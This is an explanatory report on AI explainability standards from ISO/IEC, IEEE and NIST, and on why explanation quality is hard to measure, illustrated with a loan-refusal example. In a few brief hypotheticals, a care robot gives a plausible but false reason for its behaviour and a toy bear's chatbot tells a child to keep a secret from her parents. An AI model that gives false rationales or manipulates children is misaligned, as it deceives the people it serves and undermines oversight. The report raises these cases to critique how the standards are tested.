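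According to a note to the definition, a small decision tree counts as an inherently interpretable model, but a structure with millions of parameters usually does not. The tree might check whether repayments exceed 40% of income and, if they do, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If both are true, the application is refused. The woman could follow this path in her head, which the specification calls simulatability. The path would also be a true rationale, because the tree uses nothing else.

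Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanations into the design of the system. With multi-step processing, for example, the bank could use one model to extract an applicant's income, repayments and missed payments from her bank statements. A second model would then estimate the risk from those three figures alone. A loan officer could check the figures against the statements and correct any mistakes before the second step.

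The same family includes rationale-based processing and the generation of a rationale as an auxiliary output, which give very different assurance that the rationale shaped the decision. In rationale-based processing, as researchers commonly build it, one part of a model selects a passage of text and another part decides using only that passage, so the rest of the text cannot directly affect the decision. When the rationale is an auxiliary output, the model produces its decision and a written reason side by side, and the design does not guarantee that the reason had anything to do with the decision.

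### Over-interpretation and persuasion

Annex C covers concerns and limitations, and is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements. The draft that ISO (2025) circulated in March 2025 divides the annex into human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and communication. The biases include confirmation bias, misinterpretation, over-interpretation and "abhor a vacuum", which probably refers to people's habit of filling gaps with their own guesses.

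People can over-interpret even a correct explanation. In the earlier feature attribution example, the Shapley method assigned 25 points to an applicant's high debts. She might conclude that clearing them would raise her estimated chance of repaying by 25 points. It would rise by 30, from 30% to 60%, because the score is an average and doesn't predict the effect of clearing her debts. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) attributes errors of this kind mainly to the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's belief that they understand a system in more detail than they do. They may then rely on the system too much, or dismiss it without good reason.

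The draft annex has a section on excessive persuasion, with a heading on how it interacts with people's expertise. Recent research suggests that expertise offers limited protection. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on work by Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The researchers found that AI tools that explain their reasoning may lead people to make worse decisions than tools that only make a recommendation. A loan officer shown a confident written reason could be similarly tempted to accept it, though judging loan applications differs from judging proposals.

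Explanations can also raise concerns about security and privacy. For example, if a bank tells every refused applicant exactly which change would have led to approval, a fraudster could submit false applications and use each explanation to work out what to write on the next one.

*Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) separates failures of the system from failures on the user's side. Most headings in the draft's Annex C concern how people receive and use explanations. None mentions the simpler problem of an explanation that is wrong about the model, although the text beneath them may touch on it.

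### Guidance without a pass mark

The specification calls its taxonomy and list of methods "non-exhaustive". Its scope is to describe approaches and give guidance on when they apply, whereas the original proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 6254*, offered "recommendations". In the proposal, explainability was also expected to be essential for demonstrating compliance with laws, but the published introduction says only that it "can be". ISO's editorial rules may partly explain the change in wording, and neither version would have been binding.

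A test would most likely appear in clause 7.4.2, which covers evaluating the component that produces explanations. The clause is about two pages long, but the free sample of the specification gives only its heading. Neither the scope nor BSI's announcement mentions a numerical test or a threshold. A pass mark would also be out of place in a document of this kind, so a buyer should not assume that an explanation has passed a test just because the supplier followed TS 6254.

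*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), which came out before the specification, said that "any explanation is acceptable, as there are no quantification metrics". That overstates the problem in American lending, where the law already prohibits inaccurate reasons. It is more accurate for an auditor comparing two explanation tools with no agreed score to use.

BSI's announcement claims more than the specification supports. It describes the specification as a foundation for "designing and evaluating transparent AI systems", but the specification treats transparency as a separate concept from explainability. The announcement also cites IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit to show the value of explainable AI, although the introduction to TS 6254 says that describing fairness frameworks is out of scope.

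Safety standards for road vehicles have almost the opposite weakness. They generally describe the required outcome without prescribing a method, so turning them into testable criteria takes judgement. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi (2026) examined four safety documents that apply to machine learning in automated driving and classified their demands for explanatory evidence as hard, soft or missing. One of the four, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, does list techniques such as counterfactual analysis, and links its model of cause and effect to a normative safety analysis. A carmaker can therefore judge an explanation against a stated safety purpose, whereas a bank using TS 6254 has a long list of methods and must choose the purpose itself.

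## What do the IEEE documents on transparency and explainability require?

IEEE 7001 sets out transparency levels from 0 to 5, with a separate set for each of five groups of people. A system either reaches a given level or doesn't, whereas ISO/IEC TS 6254 has no such levels. IEEE has also published a guide to explainable AI, IEEE 2894, and a working group is drafting P2976, which would define when a system counts as explainable. None of these documents fully matches TS 6254, because ISO and IEEE define both transparency and explainability differently.

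### Five groups and their levels

IEEE says the general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. The standard's scope includes software and extends beyond physical harm to psychological, economic and reputational harm, so a bank's lending model would qualify.

*IEEE P7001*, a 2021 paper by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, explains the draft that became the standard. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, chaired the working group. The draft separates the five groups because they need different information. Someone who lives with a care robot wants to predict what it will do, while an accident investigator wants to know what its sensors registered just before it hit someone.

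For the general public, including bystanders, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it records, since a delivery robot's cameras, for example, will film people who never chose to deal with it. Safety certifiers start with documents, including a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may get a simulation, the source code and everything they need to repeat the tests. For a system that learns, they would also need to know where its training data came from.

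Lawyers and expert witnesses use the information that the other groups receive, along with the company's management records. In one of the paper's examples, an ISO 9001 quality management certificate satisfies level 1 for this group, an ethical risk assessment satisfies level 2, and complete audit trails satisfy level 4.

The paper sets out the levels for end users and accident investigators in more detail:

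| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that captures the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
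| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions, in the log |
| 5 | Undefined | Tools for visualising the log |

A robot at level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3, but the levels for users are not cumulative, so a maker could provide the simulation without the manual.

Suppose a care robot hits an elderly man's chair in a dark hallway one night, and he falls. At level 1, investigators could replay the scene. At level 2, the log might show that a sensor detected an object 40 centimetres ahead while the wheels kept turning. At level 3, they would also find the robot's decision, "continue to kitchen". They would not find the reason for it until level 4, perhaps that the robot had mistaken the chair for a curtain. Level 5 would give them software that puts all this on a timeline.

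If the robot reached level 3 for users, the man himself could ask it why it had hit him. At level 4, he could have asked it beforehand what it would do if he left his chair in the hallway.

The drafters separated what happened from why for a practical reason. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* notes that driverless cars carried simple event recorders whose data showed only what went wrong. An investigator could tell from that data that a car failed to brake, but not whether it had not detected the pedestrian or had detected her and predicted that she would stop.

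The table abbreviates levels from a draft, and they apply only to robots. A later draft, from October 2021, differed somewhat. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) reviewed it in *AI Watch* for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and found that its first two levels for users included example scenarios, principles of operation and interactive training materials. Expert users had to be able to rehearse their interactions with the system. A hospital would find rehearsal more useful than an animated manual, because nurses could practise stopping a robot before they had to do it on a ward. IEEE approved the final text in December 2021, and any company that wants to claim a level should use that version.

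### Present or absent

Each level describes a property, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has it. Winfield and the other drafters chose five levels above zero as a compromise between having a reasonably fine scale and making the levels easy to tell apart.

They also had to choose between levels that most good products already met and levels that would push designers to do more. They based level 1 on what a well-designed system already had or could easily add, and made each higher level harder to meet. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics.

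Adding such a function is now much easier, because a chatbot will give a fluent answer to either question, though the answer may not be true. The drafters anticipated this problem. Their definition of transparency requires information to be "honest", and they explained that false or deceptive information cannot comply, so a care robot that always answered "I was keeping you safe" would fail.

But to discover that the answer was false, an assessor would have to find out what actually caused the behaviour, which is harder than pressing a button and hearing a reply. The draft specifies which kinds of transparency a system needs at each level and leaves the technical methods to the designer. It includes no procedure for catching a plausible but false reason.

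The same problem affects logs. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed an open standard for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. This standard could supply the common format required at level 3 for investigators. Every operational record must include the robot's clock time and a checksum (a short code that reveals damaged data), but the field for a decision and its reason is optional, so a robot could follow the format and still fail to meet level 3 because it had logged no decisions.

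The proposed recorder also overwrites its oldest records when full, so evidence may be lost if a family reports an incident late. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, which keeps the recorder from affecting the robot's behaviour. The proposal acknowledges that the robot would break this rule if it read data back from the recorder to answer "why did you just do that?". A designer who wants to reach level 3 for users and keep the recorder independent may need a second copy of the data.

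### A robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues tried out the levels on RoboTED, an invented toy teddy bear with a Wi-Fi connection, a cloud chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that people might trip over the bear, its batteries might overheat, hackers might get in, and a child might become addicted to it or believe that it cared for them. The original design had no event recorder, so the assessors assumed that the maker had added one.

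| Group | Level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2 | A manual that warns parents about the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the system and its validation |
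| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment |

This list is useful to a parent because it shows, for example, that the manual explains how to check that the maker has deleted personal data. But the bear reaches level 2 for four of the five groups without explaining any of its decisions. Suppose it told a girl to keep a secret from her parents. The log should show what she had said and how the bear replied, but level 2 would not require the maker to record why the chatbot produced that reply.

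The paper's second example instead sets levels before anyone builds the product. A fictional company, nextVac, wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. After visiting some, it chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It also records why it does not need more. The cleaner does not learn and has only a few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds, so the company considers logged reasons unnecessary.

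By that reasoning, RoboTED should log its reasons, because its chatbot can say an enormous number of things and its listeners are children. But the vacuum cleaner must log its decisions, while the bear logs only inputs and outputs. The bear's assessment records only the transparency it has. The draft leaves the choice of an adequate level to an ethical risk assessment, so parents who read "level 2" would still have to work out whether that was enough.

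### What counts as compliance

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A robot with a proper user manual therefore complies, even if it offers nothing to investigators or certifiers. If an ISO 9001 certificate is enough to reach level 1 for lawyers, as in the nextVac example, a robot might comply without its maker disclosing anything about how it makes decisions.

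Winfield and colleagues knew that this was a low bar. They wrote that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading and that a company should report the levels for all five groups. A buyer who sees "complies with IEEE 7001" in a brochure should therefore ask for the full assessment, which for the teddy bear would fit on a page.

The division into groups creates another difficulty for software that makes decisions about people. Winfield and colleagues include loan recommendation systems among the intended applications, and the October 2021 draft had a credit scoring scenario in its annex. If a woman applies for a loan through a bank's website, she is arguably an end user, and a system at level 3 would have to give her the reason for a refusal. If a loan officer enters her details, the officer is the user. The applicant may then belong to the general public, and the levels the paper describes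 for that group concern identification and data collection. She could learn that a machine had processed her application, but not why it was refused. TS 6254 avoids this problem by treating the people a system affects as a separate category.

### What the drafters found difficult

The working group did not always know what people would want transparency for, which Winfield and colleagues admit made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. For example, a care robot's log might help an insurer determine who was at fault but mean nothing to a family who wants to know whether the robot is safe to keep.

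Members also debated whether a raw log was enough or whether the system should put the information in context. Context makes a log easier to understand, but the system has to interpret its own behaviour to provide it, which may introduce errors or bias. In the hallway accident, the man would learn little from "distance 40 cm, speed 0.5 m/s", although it is hard to dispute. He could easily follow "I thought the way was clear", but that explanation is only accurate if the robot described its own processing correctly. Neural networks make this harder because an investigator can inspect every part of one without understanding what the parts do together.

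The drafters cited research by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that explanation tools made data scientists over-confident in a model. More transparency can also conflict with privacy. If RoboTED explained why it had mentioned a hospital visit, it might reveal something the child had told it in confidence.

The drafters also wanted wording general enough for every autonomous system and precise enough for a yes-or-no test. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought they did not fully succeed, because terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed sharper definitions. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a 60-page manual is accessible to an 80-year-old. The reviewers also doubted that anyone could systematically assess the highest levels, especially those involving explanations in natural language.

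They were more positive about logs. They scored how well the draft covered the requirements in the proposed EU AI Act on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave it 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for information to users. These are rough expert judgements, but the pattern makes sense, because it is much easier to check whether a log has timestamps than to establish that a user has understood an explanation.

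Winfield and colleagues expected more precise versions of IEEE 7001 for particular fields, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on. A version for lending could specify exactly what a refused applicant must receive. IEEE lists no other active projects or standards from the working group, so any such versions would have to come from elsewhere. Schor, Norval and colleagues used IEEE 7001 to study how designers understand transparency, and observed that designers often don't know how to achieve it in practice. They added that nobody yet understood how well standards with testable levels helped.

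### IEEE 2894 and how to build explainable AI

IEEE 7001 leaves the choice of methods to designers. IEEE 2894-2024, *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, approved in February 2024, is meant to help them choose. It defines explainable AI, sorts the methods into types, matches each type to applications, and covers how to evaluate performance. Because it is a guide, it sets no requirements that a supplier could fail to meet.

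IEEE (2024) describes the guide as a technological framework for increasing the trustworthiness of AI systems. It covers what people need from explanations in fields such as healthcare and finance, the tools that can explain a model, and "measurable solutions" for evaluating systems. A bank might use it to decide whether feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation would be better for applicants it has refused. TS 6254 covers similar topics and has its own four families of methods, so a company that follows both will have to reconcile two classifications.

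IEEE also says that the guide helps people evaluate and compare approaches, but its examples of performance are availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, which are mostly qualities of an AI system as a whole. Suppose the bank whose network refuses everyone from one district tests two explanation tools. Tool A works 99.9% of the time and leaks no personal data, but it wrongly attributes the refusals to applicants' debts. Tool B is offline for a day each month, but it correctly identifies the postcode as the reason. Tool A scores higher on availability, and the accuracy of the network's lending decisions doesn't distinguish the tools because it is the same with either one.

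The bank would need to measure faithfulness to see that tool B is better. The six qualities IEEE lists are only examples, so the guide may include others.

### P2976 and the word "explainable"

P2976 is more ambitious because it would set mandatory requirements. IEEE authorised the project in February 2021. The original authorisation, *Standard for XAI* (explainable AI), points out that many products were described as explainable but no standard offered a unified way to classify them. The proposed standard would define "partially explainable" and "fully or strongly explainable" systems, and a supplier would have to meet the corresponding requirements to use either label.

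The original plan also included an XML schema, a template that specifies what a file must contain and in what format. A bank buying a credit model might receive a file that listed the type of model, the explanations it could produce and its class. The bank's software could then reject any file with a missing entry, or search a hundred files for models that gave local explanations, but it could not check whether the entries were true. The schema was part of a broader aim to make AI systems easier to move from one implementation to another.

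The working group had planned to have a draft ready for ballot in January 2024, but AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI* still listed the project as pre-draft that July. The project's authorisation was due to expire on 31 December 2025. That October, IEEE (2025) published recommendations from its New Standards Committee to extend the project until 31 December 2027 and to approve a modified authorisation and a new title.

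IEEE approved the modified authorisation on 4 November 2025, and the project was still active in June 2026. IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* gives the new title, which no longer refers to interoperability, and a revised scope, which no longer includes the XML schema. It does not mention a ballot. The group could still add a schema but is not obliged to. Dropping this requirement probably makes the standard easier to finish, but it also removes the part that would have let software read suppliers' claims automatically.

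The working group shows few outward signs of activity. In late April, its IEEE calendar listed no upcoming meetings, and in June 2026 its IEEE page still showed the old title and the schema. Volunteers often arrange their work by email, so this does not prove that drafting has stopped.

The classification will be difficult to write. Ten lending rules would presumably count as fully explainable. A list of four thousand rules, or a neural network with Shapley scores, would be much harder to classify, and the published scope does not specify how the standard would treat either.

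The scope applies the labels to methods and algorithms as well as complete systems. This is hard to reconcile with TS 6254, in which explainability depends on the audience.

### One system, two verdicts

IEEE 7001 and TS 6254 are both finished, and they already conflict. The draft of IEEE 7001 that Winfield and colleagues describe defines transparency as the transfer of honest information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be relevant to the causes of the system's actions and meaningful to the stakeholder. Explainability is the part of transparency that concerns how accessible a system's internal state and decision-making are to non-experts.

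TS 6254, by contrast, excludes transparency from explainability. ISO/IEC (2025) cover transparency in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information that different stakeholders need. TS 6254 accepts justifications as well as rationales, and its audience can be experts.

The bank whose network looks only at postcodes shows how much this matters. The woman it refused also had debts above the limit in the bank's written policy, but they played no part in the decision. The table gives the likely verdicts on four ways in which people might learn about the refusal. (IEEE treats explainability as a matter of degree, so "passes" here means that a system has it to some extent.)

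| How people learn about the refusal | Explainable under TS 6254? | Transparent under IEEE 7001? | Explainable under IEEE 7001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank writes to her about her debts | Arguably passes, as a justification | Fails, because debts were not a cause | Fails |
| The bank's engineers have a technical log that identifies the postcode | Passes for the engineers | Passes for experts who can read it | Fails, because non-experts cannot use it |
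| An outside researcher tests the network and publishes the finding in plain language | Passes | Fails on a literal reading, because neither the system nor its designers supplied the information | Unclear |
| The bank writes to her about her postcode | Passes | Passes | Passes |

IEEE's definition and TS 6254 conflict most seriously over the letter about debts. Even if every sentence in the letter were true, it would not meet IEEE's definition, because it contains nothing relevant to why the network refused her. Under TS 6254, the bank could arguably call the same letter an explanation.

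A system can also pass under IEEE 7001 and fail under TS 6254. A manual that describes how a robot will behave in different circumstances meets level 1 for users, but if it gives no reasons for that behavior, it would not make the robot explainable in ISO's sense. Such a manual also does not seem to fit IEEE's own definition of transparency, which requires information relevant to causes. The bottom of the scale therefore seems more lenient than the definition.

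IEEE's definition protects the refused applicant better, but ISO's concept of an audience is more practical for experts, because it makes little sense to call a model unexplainable to engineers who have traced its decisions. ISO's experts also recognized the risk of false explanations. Soler Garrido and colleagues quote a draft of TS 6254 that called it an "open research question" whether some methods' explanations represent how a system reached its decision. The reviewers wanted the specification to discuss each method's limitations and maturity, which would have warned the bank before it chose one.

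A definition could combine the advantages of both by naming an audience and requiring the explanation to be correct. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared several competing definitions and found no universally applicable one in the research literature. They define an explanation as information that contributes to a particular group's understanding, in a given context and for a stated goal. They also propose making correctness part of the definition, which would rule out the letter about debts.

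Neither ISO nor IEEE has adopted this proposal. In the meantime, a hospital or bank that wants an "explainable" system should specify in the contract which document's definition applies and who has to understand the explanation. The contract should also require the explanation to identify the actual causes of the decision.

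## Can the quality of an explanation be measured?

A contract can require a bank's supplier to identify the actual causes of each loan refusal, but someone has to check whether it has done so. A standard needs a test that two laboratories can run separately and get the same result. This is fairly easy for predictions, because the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid and can count the model's mistakes. Explanations are harder to test because there is rarely a known correct answer to compare them with. Nobody can look up how much a woman's debts contributed to a neural network's refusal, so testers rely on indirect signs of quality, and all the common ones can mislead.

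### Two kinds of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to say what a good explanation would involve. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report also known as NISTIR 8312, proposed the following:

| Principle | What it asks for | In the case of a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons | The applicant gets a letter with a reason |
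| Meaningful | The intended reader understands it | She can follow the letter |
| Explanation accuracy | It correctly reflects why the system produced the output | The letter names her postcode, if that caused the refusal |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only where its designers meant it to, and when it is confident enough | The model passes a type of applicant it has never seen to a loan officer |

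Explanation accuracy differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the system got the answer right. If the network refuses the woman because of her postcode, and she would have defaulted, the decision is correct, but a letter blaming her debts is still wrong. A bank could also accurately explain a mistaken refusal. A supplier that advertises 95% decision accuracy has therefore provided no evidence that its explanations are accurate.

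NIST's third principle rules out the letter about debts, which ISO/IEC TS 6254 arguably allows. NIST's report reviews many tests of explanation accuracy, such as deleting the pixels an explanation marks as important, but requires none of them. Phillips and colleagues wrote that decision accuracy had established measures, while researchers were still developing measures for explanation accuracy. They also wanted any measure to be flexible, because a short letter to an applicant has to omit details an engineer would need.

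A tester also could not simply compare the network's reasons with a loan officer's. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgements and found those explanations "largely unreliable".

### Shapley values and the missing baseline

Shapley attribution looks like a good candidate for a standard because it rests on a precise formula. It treats the features of an application as players in a game and divides the output among them. For d features, the score of feature i is

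φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight that gives every possible order of joining an equal say.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Shapley values are the only attribution method with four attractive properties. The scores add up to the amount being explained, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero, and when two models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the separate models.

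But the formula is unique only after someone defines v(S). Most models cannot run on an incomplete application, so the analyst must fill in the missing features with substitute values, called the baseline.

Suppose a model multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 if an applicant has high debts, x₂ is 1 if she has missed a payment, and an output of 1 means refusal. The model refuses only people with both problems. The woman has both, so her input is (1,1). The table shows her scores with two different baselines.

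| Features taken from her application | Output with baseline (0,0) | Output with baseline (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | f(0,0) = 0 | f(0,1) = 0 |
| Her debts only | f(1,0) = 0 | f(1,1) = 1 |
| Her missed payment only | f(0,1) = 0 | f(0,1) = 0 |
| Both | f(1,1) = 1 | f(1,1) = 1 |
| **Score for debts** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Score for missed payment** | 1/2 | 0 |

With the baseline (0,0), the output changes only when the analyst adds the second feature. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit. The baseline (0,1) describes someone who, like the woman, has missed a payment. She differs from that person only in her debts, so the debts get all the credit.

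Both calculations are correct, but one compares her with someone with a clean record, whom the bank would have approved, and the other with someone who had also missed a payment. If a standard required only that laboratories use Shapley values, one laboratory could report that the missed payment accounted for half of the refusal and another that it accounted for none.

In practice, the baseline is usually a sample of past cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), on the most popular software for Shapley scores, points out that changing the sample changes the quantity the software estimates. More computing time would therefore not make the two laboratories' scores agree if they used different samples.

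The analyst must also decide whether to account for correlations between features. In the earlier bank example, the network refuses all 200 applicants from one district, approves the other 800, and ignores debts. High debts are common in the district (160 of the 200) and rare elsewhere (40 of the 800). The average output is 0.2 and the woman's is 1, so her scores must add up to 0.8.

In the interventional version, the analyst fills in a missing postcode at random from all 1,000 applicants. The applicant's postcode then gets the full 0.8 and her debts get nothing. In the conditional version, the analyst draws the postcode from the 200 applicants who share her high debts, 160 of whom live in the district. Her debts alone then raise the expected output from 0.2 to 0.8, so the postcode scores 0.5 and the debts score 0.3. The bank could cite the conditional Shapley score to support its letter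 about debts, although the debts made no difference to the decision.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in lending data. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a data preparation step, grouping ages into bands, shifted the importance scores.

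A standard could specify all these choices, so the two laboratories would get the same numbers. The committee would still have to decide, without help from the formula, which comparison an applicant deserves.

### What the experiments found

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made doubts about explanation methods hard to ignore. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks, which are the numbers learned in training, with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output. This gradually erased everything the networks had learned, so a map that explained their behaviour should have changed too.

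Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but classified new images no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

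Simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM passed both tests. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts these as the only two full passes. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, produced maps that looked much the same after randomisation, even though the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely. A standard therefore could not rely on assessors judging such maps by eye.

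Sarpong and Commey point out that passing is only a minimum requirement. A program that used a network's weights to generate random scores would pass the weight test, because new weights would give new scores.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applied the same idea to the measures themselves, testing ways of scoring a description of what one unit in a network responds to. A description's score should have fallen when it was changed to cover too many images. Recall, which measures how many of the relevant images a description covers, did not fall at all. On that measure, "animals" would get a perfect score as a description of a unit that responds only to dogs.

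Another difficulty is that explanation methods contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had encountered explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of top features that two methods put in the same position. If one method ranks debts first, missed payments second and income third, and another ranks debts first, income second and missed payments third, they choose the same three features but their rank agreement is one third. For the top 11 words in news articles, rank agreement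 was mostly below 0.1.

On photographs, SHAP did agree closely with LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to altered copies of an input. The correlation between their rankings was 0.90 when both scored the same large regions of the image. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which both scored single pixels, was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

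Disagreement does not prove that either explanation is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that it reveals something about the model only if the methods share a baseline and similar choices, and the multiplication example supports them. An auditor with two conflicting rankings still cannot tell from the rankings which one to believe. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make an auditor's job easier, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

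Later researchers studied how explanations depend on the model rather than the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions, and found that the attributions still differed by model type. A bank that replaced its model could therefore refuse the same people but have to give them different reasons.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem has no complete solution when features are closely related. Suppose salary and monthly bank deposits carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on salary, and the next may produce an equally good model that relies more on deposits. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, a stable ranking has to stay the same, and a complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, so no ranking can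 be all three. The paper includes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and works out which compromises are possible. An obvious compromise for a lender would be to report the two features as tied.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only the scores can work out how a model would respond to a change in its input. Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

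The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range that interests the user. The possible models must include fairly simple functions built from straight-line pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Under these conditions, a user cannot count on doing better than random guessing.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose it uses only income, and it estimates the woman's chance of repaying at 50% and the baseline applicants' average at 70%. Because the method is complete, her income must score −20 points. If she earned €1,000 more, her estimate might rise to 55% or fall to 45%. The score would be −20 in both cases because it depends on her current estimate and the baseline average, but she is asking what would happen if her income were slightly higher.

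This is a worst-case result, and the scores are still right for some models, such as linear ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

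*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) extends the negative result and shows when it no longer holds. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some ways the model might treat other cases that the prediction hasn't already ruled out. Shapley scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree's depth is limited.

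The same applies to counterfactuals. Suppose the bank tells the woman that she would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt. If the model can be any smooth function, she might still be refused after cutting her debt by €3,100. The statement becomes informative if we know a cap on how fast the model's output can change. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying this kind of information with the explanation, and a standard could easily require it. The supplier would have to establish the cap, which is likely to be harder for a large network than for a small decision tree.

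### Deletion tests

When testers have no correct explanation to compare against, they often use deletion. They remove features from an input, starting with the highest-scored, and watch how the output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing the top few features should change the output quickly.

Removing a feature means replacing it with another value, and the test result can depend on which value is used. In the multiplication example, replacing the missed payment with 0 cancels the refusal, so the missed payment seems essential, but replacing it with the baseline value of 1 changes nothing. The tester therefore has to choose a baseline again, and may not be able to tell from the test which is better. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared two baselines on models of physical processes and found no meaningful difference in faithfulness scores, even though different baselines can produce unrelated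 maps.

Deletion also creates strange inputs. Few real applicants have no income and mortgage repayments of €1,500 a month, so the output may change because the network has never seen such a case. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2019 by retraining the network after each removal. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods picked out important features no better than chance in this test. But retraining has the same weakness as ablation, because the new network may find a substitute for the missing feature, which hides how much the original relied on it.

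Other faithfulness tests exist, but taking the majority result does not settle the matter. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. A supplier could therefore choose a test that its product passes.

### Agreement with a simpler model

Another common test is for surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one. It measures how often the two give the same answer, much like ISO's behavioural accuracy.

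Suppose a surrogate agrees with the bank's network on 940 of 1,000 applications, or 94%. All 60 disagreements could be among 100 self-employed applicants. The surrogate would then match the network for every employee but only 40% of the self-employed, and would probably give most of the self-employed the wrong reasons.

Researchers have found real gaps of this kind, though smaller ones. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), a small decision tree imitated a medical model 8.1 percentage points better for one sex than for the other, while the medical model's own performance differed by only 3.6 points. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two measures that would expose the problem. One is the largest gap between any group and the average, which is 54 points in the self-employed example, and the other is the average gap between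 groups. A standard could require both if it also specified which groups to check.

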